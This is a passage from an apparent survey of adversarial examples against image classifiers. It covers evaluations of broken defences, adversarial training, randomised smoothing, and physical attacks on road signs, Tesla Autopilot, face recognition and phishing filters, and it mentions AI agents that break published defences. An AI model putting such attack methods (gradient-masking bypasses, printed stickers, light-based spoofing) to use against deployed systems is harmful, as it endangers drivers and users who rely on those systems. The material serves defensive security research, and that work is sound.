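Human vision isn't completely immune, however. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used ten networks, with a layer that imitated the blur of the human eye, to design changes of up to 32 brightness steps to each pixel value. They showed images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, they added the same pattern upside down. Most people did worse with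 the pattern the right way up (22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage).

The brief exposure mattered, since people with unlimited time could generally still name the right class. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. People may be more robust when they have time to look, perhaps because the brain can then use its feedback connections. Or they may be just as vulnerable, but to changes that attacks designed on networks cannot produce.

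Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, each altered towards a different wrong class, and had to pick the one that looked more like one of those classes, such as "cat". With changes of at most 2 brightness steps, they picked the version altered towards that class on 52 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A network not used to design the changes picked that version on 85.3 per cent of trials. Even with changes of up to 16 steps, people made few mistakes when asked what a single image showed.

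Other experiments have produced conflicting results about how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably guess how a machine will label images designed to fool it, including some that look like static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement dropped to near chance when the researchers controlled the choice of images and of possible answers.

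The small shift that Veerabadran and colleagues measured supports the idea that networks respond to real patterns in images, but it hardly weakens the case that human vision proves a classifier can avoid the problem. A more serious gap in that case is that every attack tested on people was designed against a network. Nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain, so these experiments show that people withstand attacks transferred from networks, but not that they would withstand the best attack on their own vision.

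### When accuracy and robustness conflict

On the two spheres, accuracy and robustness improve together. They can conflict in the earlier example with 10,000 weak coordinates if it also includes one independent feature that indicates the right class 90 per cent of the time and that the attacker cannot flip. This example follows the construction by Tsipras and colleagues.

The most accurate classifier adds 55 to the sum of the weak coordinates if the new feature indicates +1, subtracts 55 if it indicates −1, and answers according to the sign of the total. The weight is 55 because the feature is right 90 per cent of the time, which gives odds of 9 to 1, and a sum of 55 in these data is equally strong evidence. The table shows what happens if the classifier gives the feature more or less weight. The attack is again a shift of 0.04 in every weak coordinate.

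| Points for the new feature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (weak coordinates only) | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 55 (most accurate) | 98.8% | 6.7% |
| 200 | 95.0% | 45.0% |
| 300 | 91.6% | 75.7% |
| New feature only | 90.0% | 90.0% |

No classifier can have both high clean accuracy on this data and high accuracy under this attack. Let a be the classifier's clean error rate when the new feature is wrong, and b its clean error rate when the feature is right. The overall clean error rate is 0.1a + 0.9b. The attack makes the weak coordinates match the other class, so an attacked input with a right feature looks like a clean input of that class with a wrong feature, and vice versa. The classifier labels the attacked input correctly only when it would mislabel the clean input it resembles, so its accuracy under attack is 0.9a + 0.1b, which is at most nine times the clean error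 rate. A classifier with 98.8 per cent clean accuracy therefore has at most about 11 per cent accuracy under this attack.

The conflict disappears if the feature that the attacker cannot flip is always right, because a classifier can then ignore the weak coordinates without losing accuracy. Whether photographs resemble the example depends on how accurate a classifier can be using only their robust features. In experiments by Fawzi and colleagues, adversarial training raised the error rate of a CIFAR-10 network from 3.9 to 16.0 per cent. But people recognise photographs accurately and robustly, so part of this increase may come from the training method rather than the images.

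### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

Shafahi and colleagues say that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed question, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how the size of a perturbation is measured. It also depends on what the classifier is allowed to output. A classifier that can output "don't know" can label only a small part of the space and avoid wrong labels elsewhere, although an attacker can still push ordinary images into the "don't know" region.

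Whether adversarial perturbations are unavoidable for every classifier depends on the data and on the size of change allowed. Mathematicians have proved that they are unavoidable in particular cases, such as data spread uniformly over a cube, with changes measured by L2 distance. There is no such proof for photographs and changes too small to notice, and human vision is evidence that a classifier could avoid them in that case.

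The high-resolution experiments and the network trained on 50 million points support the claim that current training methods cannot avoid vulnerability to adversarial perturbations, but there is no general proof. The simpler network solved the sphere task perfectly, which shows that a suitable design with enough data can succeed on at least one problem.

The statement that no classifier has yet avoided adversarial perturbations describes the results so far and requires no theorem. One classifier as accurate and robust as people on photographs would disprove both that statement and the claim that no classifier can be robust on photographs.

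## What defences have achieved

Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to build a robust classifier for photographs. Most published defences failed once someone designed an attack specifically against them. Adversarial training has held up and makes networks much harder to attack, but it doesn't guarantee robustness. Randomised smoothing does give a guarantee, though only against very small changes.

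### How a hidden gradient gives a false result

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without offering a proof. Seven relied on hiding the gradient. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets the designers had set.

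Rounding is a simple way to hide a gradient. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing it to the network. Pixels of 0.52, 0.53 and 0.54 all become 0.5. A tiny change to the pixel makes no difference to the output, so the gradient is zero, and PGD stays where it started and finds no adversarial example. But a change of 8/255, about 0.03, takes the pixel from 0.53 to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. The network's input therefore changes by 0.1, more than three times as much as the attacker changed the pixel.

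An attacker can get round this by running the image through the real rounding step but computing the gradient as if that step had left the image unchanged. A rounded image is close to the original, so this gradient points in roughly the right direction. Athalye and colleagues call the method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. If a defence alters the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. The table shows how four of the defences performed against these methods.

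| Defence | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Coding each brightness value as a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the photograph to remove the perturbation | over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the photograph at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving the image towards more probable images | 46% | 9% |

The designers of the random resizing defence had considered an attack over more of the random choices and dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

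Hiding the gradient can also make a working defence less effective. The brightness code combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80 per cent. The new attack cut this to 30 per cent, well below what adversarial training achieves alone, probably because the network had trained against an attack that the code had weakened. Adversarial training alone was one of two defences that Athalye and colleagues could not break, keeping 47 per cent accuracy at a budget of about 8/255. The other was a variant of it, with a claimed accuracy of only 16 per cent at half that budget.

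Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a defence is hiding its gradient:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than PGD.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- Random changes cause errors where gradient attacks find none.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

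The network with the brightness code showed one of these signs in its designers' tests. It kept 80 per cent accuracy under their white-box attack, but only 67 per cent on adversarial examples made on another network.

### Thirteen more defences

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it targets. Almost no designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined whether this had made published defences more reliable. They chose thirteen from recent machine-learning conferences and got past all of them, usually reducing accuracy to that of a classifier without the defence. They contacted every team of designers. One did not reply, and the rest agreed that the attacks worked.

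The designers' own attacks had failed for several reasons. Many designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had maximised a loss that could rise without bringing the classifier closer to an error, so even a perfect search might have found no adversarial input. Some defences combined many parts, and their designers had attacked the whole when defeating one or two parts would have been enough.

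The successful attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the designers' own. One defence kept the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, so that a tiny change to the input could make the output jump. Its designers intended this to make the gradient useless, but an attacker can also search by querying the network, without any gradient. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody had yet shown that the thirteen ideas work, not that the ideas are worthless.

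### A defence that fell to one line of code

In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main computer security conferences, accepted a defence called Sabre, which cleans an image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Its designers reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded 11 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent against the best earlier defence.

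Some reported results were impossible. In the blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) points to a figure of over 60 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits when each pixel may change by 0.5. An attacker can then turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. On recordings of spoken commands, the reported accuracy was higher under PGD (about 96 per cent) than without an attack (about 84 per cent).

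Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced the error to one line of the evaluation code. The designers had applied BPDA, a method for exposing hidden gradients, to the cleaning step. That step already had a usable gradient, and BPDA replaced it with a much worse one. When Carlini removed the BPDA wrapper, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0 per cent. On handwritten digits it fell below 5 per cent, and then to 0 per cent when the attack ran for 100 steps instead of 7.

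The designers accepted this result and changed the defence three times. Carlini broke each new version with another one-line change:

1. The designers added a rounding function with a gradient that pointed away from the adversarial examples. Carlini applied BPDA to it, and every attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded, although in this case on a network that he had trained himself.
2. They then rounded values to a few fixed levels, which made the gradient zero and produced an apparent robust accuracy of 90 per cent. Carlini left out the rounding while computing the attack and restored it for the final test, where accuracy was 0 per cent.
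3. They removed the rounding, and PGD now raised accuracy to 100 per cent. Carlini reversed the direction of its steps, and accuracy fell to 4 per cent.

Carlini says he has broken more than 30 published defences. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, but AI agents can now do part of the work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can attack 51 working implementations of published defences, given each paper and its code. The best single agent succeeded 21 per cent of the time. In the final version of the paper (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a group of agents broke 37 per cent of the published defences and 87 per cent of a set rewritten as exercises. These agents used models from 2025 or earlier, and models from late 2026 would probably do better.

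Some cleaning steps work for reasons other than hiding the gradient from the attacker. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress an image and rebuild it before classification. Under adaptive attack, the accuracy of one defence collapsed, while those that rebuilt more realistic images lost little accuracy.

Defences of language models have also failed against adaptive attacks, although *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that developers have greatly increased the effort an attacker needs.

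### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues introduced in 2017, looks for parameters θ that keep the loss small even after the worst change within the budget:

minimise over θ: average over training examples (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of the loss on (x + d, y) ]

The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the defender's. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD stands in for it:

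1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the network's current parameters. A common choice at a budget of 8/255 is ten steps of 2/255 each.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked images with respect to the parameters, and move the parameters a small step against it.
4. Take the next batch and attack it anew, because the network has changed.

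In the example with 10,000 weak coordinates and one feature that the attacker cannot flip, this procedure would push a classifier to rely on that feature, because relying on the weak coordinates produces a large loss under attack.

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate that with ten steps, each round of training takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary round. Larger networks and training sets also improve robustness, but they require still more compute.

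Training with a single gradient step takes much less computation, but it can fail abruptly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network still resists the single-step attack but loses nearly all its resistance to PGD. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 43.2 per cent robust accuracy for a fast method from 2020. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a faster training recipe that collapsed in half its runs. With a safeguard added, all four runs stayed stable and reached about 50.5 per cent on a small network, almost the same as with multi-step training.

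### Results on CIFAR-10

Most researchers compare defences on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Three use gradients, and the fourth, the Square attack, works without them. The table shows how the best results have improved. The 2017 figure comes from the attacks that Athalye and colleagues ran, and the rest from AutoAttack.

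| Year | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Original adversarial training | 47% |
| 2019 | Trained with extra unlabelled photographs | 59.5% |
| 2023 | Trained with millions of synthetic images | 70.7% |
| 2023 | Similar training, improved network design | 71.1% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.7% |
| 2024 | The same network with an added filter | 75.3% |

Much of the progress came from training on more images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers use image generators to make similar ones. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their 2024 network on 300 million different synthetic images.

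Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, improved that network without retraining it. They computed each channel's mean value over the training images and added a filter that replaces any value close to that mean with the mean itself, on the theory that small variations around the mean reveal little about the class but are useful to an attacker. Robust accuracy rose from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent, and clean accuracy barely changed. The filter passes no gradient for the values it replaces, which could make gradient attacks look weaker than they are, though the Square attack is a partial check on this.

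In July 2026, the filtered network was still the most robust of the 98 in this category that Bunzel surveyed in *VanillaBench* (2026). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the unfiltered version first on RobustBench. The two papers therefore rank the same underlying network first but disagree about the filter.

The filtered network labels 93.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best ordinary classifier. Under attack, its accuracy drops by another 18 points. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports an ordinary network whose accuracy falls from 94.8 per cent on unaltered images to 0 under attack.

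Bunzel argues that papers on robust networks usually leave out how accurate an ordinary network could be, which hides part of the loss in accuracy. On average, the clean accuracy of the robust CIFAR-10 networks in the survey was 12 points below that of the best ordinary classifier and 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The second figure is the better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, and some of that reduction may reflect the conflict between accuracy and robustness described earlier.

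Harder image collections give lower results. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, Amini and colleagues reached 44.8 per cent at the same budget. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of larger photographs, they reached 62.1 per cent, but at half the budget.

Like any measured robust accuracy, these figures are upper limits, and they apply only to the kind of change used in training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training does not carry over to other threat models and becomes difficult with very large models.

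### Whether larger networks would solve it

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power would be enough. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. For perfect synthetic images, their main formula is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E. For CIFAR-10 this floor corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent.

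The formulas also showed that earlier researchers had used their computing power inefficiently. With the same computation as the 70.7 per cent network of 2023, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of its size and reached 71.6 per cent. But relying on size alone soon becomes impractical. They estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024, whereas their record network took just over 10²¹ operations.

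To understand the 90 per cent limit, the researchers examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network got wrong under attack. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to classify the altered images. They judged 727 invalid because the original label no longer fitted. For 39 per cent of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network.

If people classified all the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5 per cent, close to the predicted limit. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same problem with handwritten digits.

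The two estimates agree on 90 per cent, which is suggestive, but neither is firm. One is an extrapolation far beyond the largest experiment, and it covers a single family of networks and 2024 training methods. The other is based on three people, all from the research team. The study gives good reason to doubt that larger networks alone will solve the problem soon, but it does not show what a new training method could achieve.

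Later work supports the view that larger models are somewhat more robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that making an image model ten times as large lowers the average success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points. But that average mostly covers random changes, masks and natural corruption, so it is weak evidence about the worst case.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) analyses adversarial training of language models that classify spam. The target was to keep the success rate of GCG, a gradient-based attack on text, below 10 per cent. A model ten times as large needed about 62 per cent fewer training examples to reach this target, and less computation relative to its original training. But no model, whatever its size, reached the target when trained with a weaker attack that picks text at random.

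*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation at the time of answering can make vision-language models much more robust, but only if their training has prepared them to use it.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* estimates the number of dimensions in which images can vary while a network remains at least 90 per cent confident that they belong to one class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in only about 10. Among 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower estimates, but even the most robust accepted a far wider range of images than people would.

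### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training cannot rule out a stronger attack. Some researchers therefore try to prove a certified radius, a distance from an input within which the classifier's answer cannot change. By 2019 exact methods of proof worked only for networks of moderate size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that applies to any classifier, however large, once it is wrapped in a simple procedure:

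1. Make many copies of the input and add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
2. Classify every copy with the original classifier, called the base classifier.
3. Answer with the class that the base classifier gives most often.

The combined procedure is the smoothed classifier. If the base classifier gives the leading class with probability p, and p is more than one half, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

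R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function. A normally distributed number has probability p of falling below the point that is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so noise of 0.25 gives a certified radius of 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. With the same noise, p = 0.9 gives a radius of only 0.32.

The proof uses the base classifier that would be easiest to defeat. Suppose it labels 99 per cent of the noisy copies correctly. In the worst case, all its errors lie beyond a flat boundary 0.58 from the original image, which is 2.33 times the noise's standard deviation (σ = 0.25). If the attacker moves the image a distance t straight towards this boundary, the share of copies still labelled correctly is Φ(2.33 − t/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This share is 91 per cent for a change of 0.25 and 63 per cent for a change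 of 0.5, and the correct class keeps its majority until the share falls to 50 per cent at 0.58. Every other base classifier that labels 99 per cent of the copies correctly does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for all of them.

This is the same geometry that, as described earlier, puts many noisy copies of an image close to an error. Individual copies may still lie next to errors, but a small change to the image cannot alter the classification of enough copies to reverse the majority.

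Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class and another 100,000 to find a value that p exceeds with 99.9 per cent confidence. Relying on an estimate limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, they can only conclude that p is above about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95 for noise of 0.25.

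More noise allows a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognise, even for a base classifier trained on noisy images. The table gives results for ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown.

| L2 radius | Noise (σ) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
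| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Classifying one without certifying the result requires far fewer copies of the photograph, and took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

### What the certificate does not cover

A radius of 0.58 is small for a photograph. Changing each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 colour image by a single brightness step gives an L2 distance of about 1.5, which is outside the guarantee. The usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of about 12. An attack outside the radius may still fail, but the certificate does not guarantee it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people cannot see.

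The guarantee also does not cover changes that are large in the L2 norm but leave the content intact, such as a sticker on a road sign or a photograph from another angle. The certified label can still be wrong. If the smoothed classifier labels a cat as a dog, the certificate guarantees only that it will give the same label to every image within the radius.

Because the method estimates p from a sample, each certificate has up to a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong. The procedure also gives no answer when the vote is too close, which happened for 12 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs with 100 copies and 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by changing an image so that the vote is nearly tied, which can prevent an answer even inside the certified radius.

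## When the limit matters in a deployed system

None of these defences protects a classifier against every small change, so anyone who relies on a classifier has to consider what harm a wrong answer would do. An attack causes harm only if the attacker can control the classifier's input, the surrounding system acts on the answer, and nothing else catches the mistake in time. The attacker also needs a reason to prefer this method to an easier one.

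### Road signs and spectacle frames

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues designed the road-sign stickers that NIST describes (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). An attacker with a digital image can set every pixel, but a sticker has to be printable and work from many distances and angles. The team therefore optimised the stickers over many photographs of the sign and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. To decide where to put the stickers, they first allowed changes anywhere on the sign and noted where the largest ones appeared.

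The researchers tested the stickers on two classifiers they had built. One of them recognised 17 kinds of American sign and was right on 91 per cent of its test images. It classified a real stop sign with the stickers on it as "speed limit 45" from all 15 camera positions, which were 5 to 40 feet away. It made the same error in 84.8 per cent of the frames sampled from video shot from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour. Stickers that imitated graffiti worked from only two-thirds of the positions.

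The attack was white-box, and a person cropped each picture to the sign before it went to the classifier. With less exact cropping, the classifier gave the attacker's intended answer 70 per cent of the time, although 90 per cent of its answers were still wrong. A real car also needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputed that the stickers would work on such detectors. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version had defeated one such detector.

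Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned spectacle frames and wore them in front of face-recognition networks. All three wearers avoided recognition at least 80 per cent of the time. Impersonating a chosen person was less reliable. A white man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87 per cent of attempts, and a South Asian woman passed as a Middle Eastern man in 88 per cent, but a Middle Eastern man passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13 per cent.

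These attackers also knew the networks' parameters. The networks recognised only 10 or 143 people, including the wearers, and the team had trained them on about 40 pictures of each person. Sharif and colleagues also report an impersonation attack on a commercial system whose internals they did not know.

### The Tesla test of 2019

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on a Tesla Model S running 2018 software. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, recognised lanes from camera images alone. According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, the system handled broken or partly hidden lane markings well, but three small stickers on the road made it steer into the oncoming lane.

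The researchers had broken into the Autopilot computer and reverse-engineered its software, so they knew a great deal about the system. But someone repeating the lane attack would only have to put stickers on the road in front of the target car, without hacking it. The lab also steered the car with a gamepad, but that required hacking its computer and did not involve adversarial perturbations.

In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published in full, Tesla said the stickers were "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. This makes the driver the second check on the classifier. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites later work by Sato and colleagues, in which patches on the road made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane within a driver's reaction time, so even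 an attentive driver might respond too late.

### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed stickers to fool two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They reproduced three methods of hiding a sign, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and drove towards the signs at up to 5 miles an hour on a rooftop car park. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector, three times each.

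Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and both hid a stop sign from the same car model. The other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with the average of 51.6 per cent that the original papers reported for transfer between models. Three runs are too few to judge any one combination, since an attack that works half the time will fail three times in a row one time in eight. But the 28 unsuccessful combinations failed in all 84 of their runs, which is good evidence that these attacks do not transfer reliably to commercial cars.

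One possible reason is that three of the four car models kept a sign in memory until they had passed it, even when the researchers showed it for one second and then hid it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90 per cent chance at each, it has only a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of hiding the sign throughout.

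The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. An attacker with a 10 per cent chance at each of ten moments succeeds 65 per cent of the time. Memory cannot explain every failed attack, because the stickers never defeated the model without memory, though they did defeat one that remembers signs.

Several attacks from 2026 had stronger effects, but not on commercial cars. *Off the Rails* (2026) applied patches to recorded drives, and the rate at which one driving program came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9 to 22.8 per cent. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of 66 to 73 per cent for camouflage on a 1:18 scale model of a car. *Beyond Crash* (2026) used a small hobby vehicle for its physical tests, with the patches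 on a screen carried by another vehicle. Such results may not hold for a complete car. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* notes that an attack can make a detector miss over 70 per cent of objects and still have no effect on a full driving system, which also tracks objects and plans ahead.

### What real attackers do

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) looked for adversarial examples among phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The pages came from the July 2022 records of a commercial detector that relies on image classifiers. The detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent the 9,174 it was uncertain about to human analysts. The team went through 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial.

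The tricks on those pages were simple, and some pages combined several. Twenty-five changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo, 20 used cropping and 16 left the name out. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that the attackers computed gradients, but acknowledge that they cannot prove how anyone made a page. Their sample contains only pages that the detector was uncertain about, so it excludes any attack that made the detector confidently accept a phishing page.

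In a 2021 contest, participants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page. The winners, two specialists, used 320 queries but took 42 days, partly because they waited to see how others did. Someone working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. The number of queries, a common measure in research papers, is therefore a poor guide to how much effort an attack takes.

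Attackers may also have trouble reaching the classifier. Facebook's defences against spam have four layers. The first three check for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity, and the fourth is a classifier that examines the content. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, which makes it hard to search for weaknesses by sending queries.

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to deployed systems with millions of users for *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020). They agreed with Gilmer and colleagues that the usual attacks, which make small changes to an input, are not a significant concern in practice, partly because most attackers cannot make such changes. Many of the weaknesses they found came from how ordinary program code combined the outputs of several models. For example, when one model failed to reject an invalid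 input, the next had to process data it was not designed for. Even attackers who knew every component seldom succeeded at the first attempt, so the team recommended that systems stop answering after several suspicious inputs.

Eykholt, who led the road-sign study, later criticised research that assumes attackers have too much access. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues examine a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attack assumes that a doctor or nurse knows the detector's internals and, even in a weaker version, about 24,700 of the week's access requests. The researchers estimate that a doctor would see about 140. Anyone with enough technical access to carry out the attack could probably bypass the detector altogether.

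### Visible attacks on face recognition

An attacker at an unattended door camera has little reason to hide a perturbation from people. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes shining coloured light on a printed portrait to make a face recognition system accept it as a live face. The best physical set-up defeated a complete research system 88 per cent of the time. The light and tripod cost less than $38.

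In one survey, 40 people who said they worked in industry compared kinds of attack. Seventy-eight per cent judged attacks that were not limited to small changes, most of them visible, to be more harmful than attacks that were, and 98 per cent judged them easier to carry out. More than half still thought that companies should not underestimate small-change attacks.

The survey is weak evidence about how much harm these attacks cause. Cao and colleagues recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked for their opinions after showing them descriptions and success rates of the attacks, including the coloured-light attack. That attack was also much less effective on two companies' products, succeeding on 10.6 and 3.2 per cent of 500 photographs. The team had to pick colours at random because its access was limited, so a better-informed attacker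 might succeed more often.

### Whether robustness is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most organisations would lose more from a robust classifier's extra errors than they would gain in protection. In their model, A is the accuracy of an ordinary classifier, z is the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error caused by an attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack defeats the ordinary classifier, while the robust one is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. The two classifiers then cost the same when

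cₐ × p × (A − z) = cₙ × (1 − p) × z

The left side is the loss the robust classifier prevents on attacks, and the right side is the loss from its extra errors on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error cause the same loss, the equation simplifies to z = pA. If an ordinary classifier is 95 per cent accurate and 1 per cent of inputs are attacks, a robust one is worthwhile only if it is at least 94.05 per cent accurate.

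With the average loss of 7.6 points from Bunzel's survey and an A of 95 per cent, the formula gives these break-even points:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | How costly an attack error must be, compared with an ordinary error |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 87 times |
| 1% | 8.6 times |
| 5% | 1.7 times |
| 20% | 0.35 times |

The result depends heavily on the share of attacks, which can change quickly because attackers who find a method that works have a reason to use it more. The formula also leaves out the cost of training, and including it would make robustness less attractive.

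Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper measures, such as requiring users to register, retraining the model often enough that an attack soon stops working, and checking a random sample of decisions by hand. In one of their cases, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass face recognition at a Chinese government tax office and fraudulently obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest that in-person registration and a cryptographic key would have protected the office better than face recognition.

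### Opponents who adapt every day

The same paper accepts that some organisations do need robust classifiers, including governments, banks and companies that supply models for other firms' software. The need is greatest when attackers can study the product. Cylance, an antivirus program, used a list of features typical of harmless software to avoid false alarms. Anyone who bought the program could work out the list and add strings from it to malware, which Cylance then classed as harmless. The good-word attack on spam filters works the same way. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few remedies.

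Spam, malware, fraud and content filters face attackers who retry after a failure and reuse whatever works, so even a low success rate can be enough. If each attempt has an independent 3.2 per cent chance, the lower of the two rates for commercial face recognition, 50 attempts give an 80 per cent chance of at least one success. An attacker can then send the successful file or message to thousands of people, much as files with one shared structure got past the PDF detector described earlier.

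Most phishers blur logos instead of computing gradients, but the difference hardly matters to the operator of a phishing filter, because the blurred logos still get through. The usual kind of robustness, which covers only changes that are small in some norm, is a partial remedy because it may not stop a blurred logo.

Adversarial attacks are also becoming easier to design. Much of the evidence that attackers prefer simple tricks dates from 2020 to 2022, when designing an attack on a particular classifier took a specialist. AI agents can now break many published defences on their own. Raff and colleagues themselves expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest option if companies improve only their other security.

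### A malware filter with a second check

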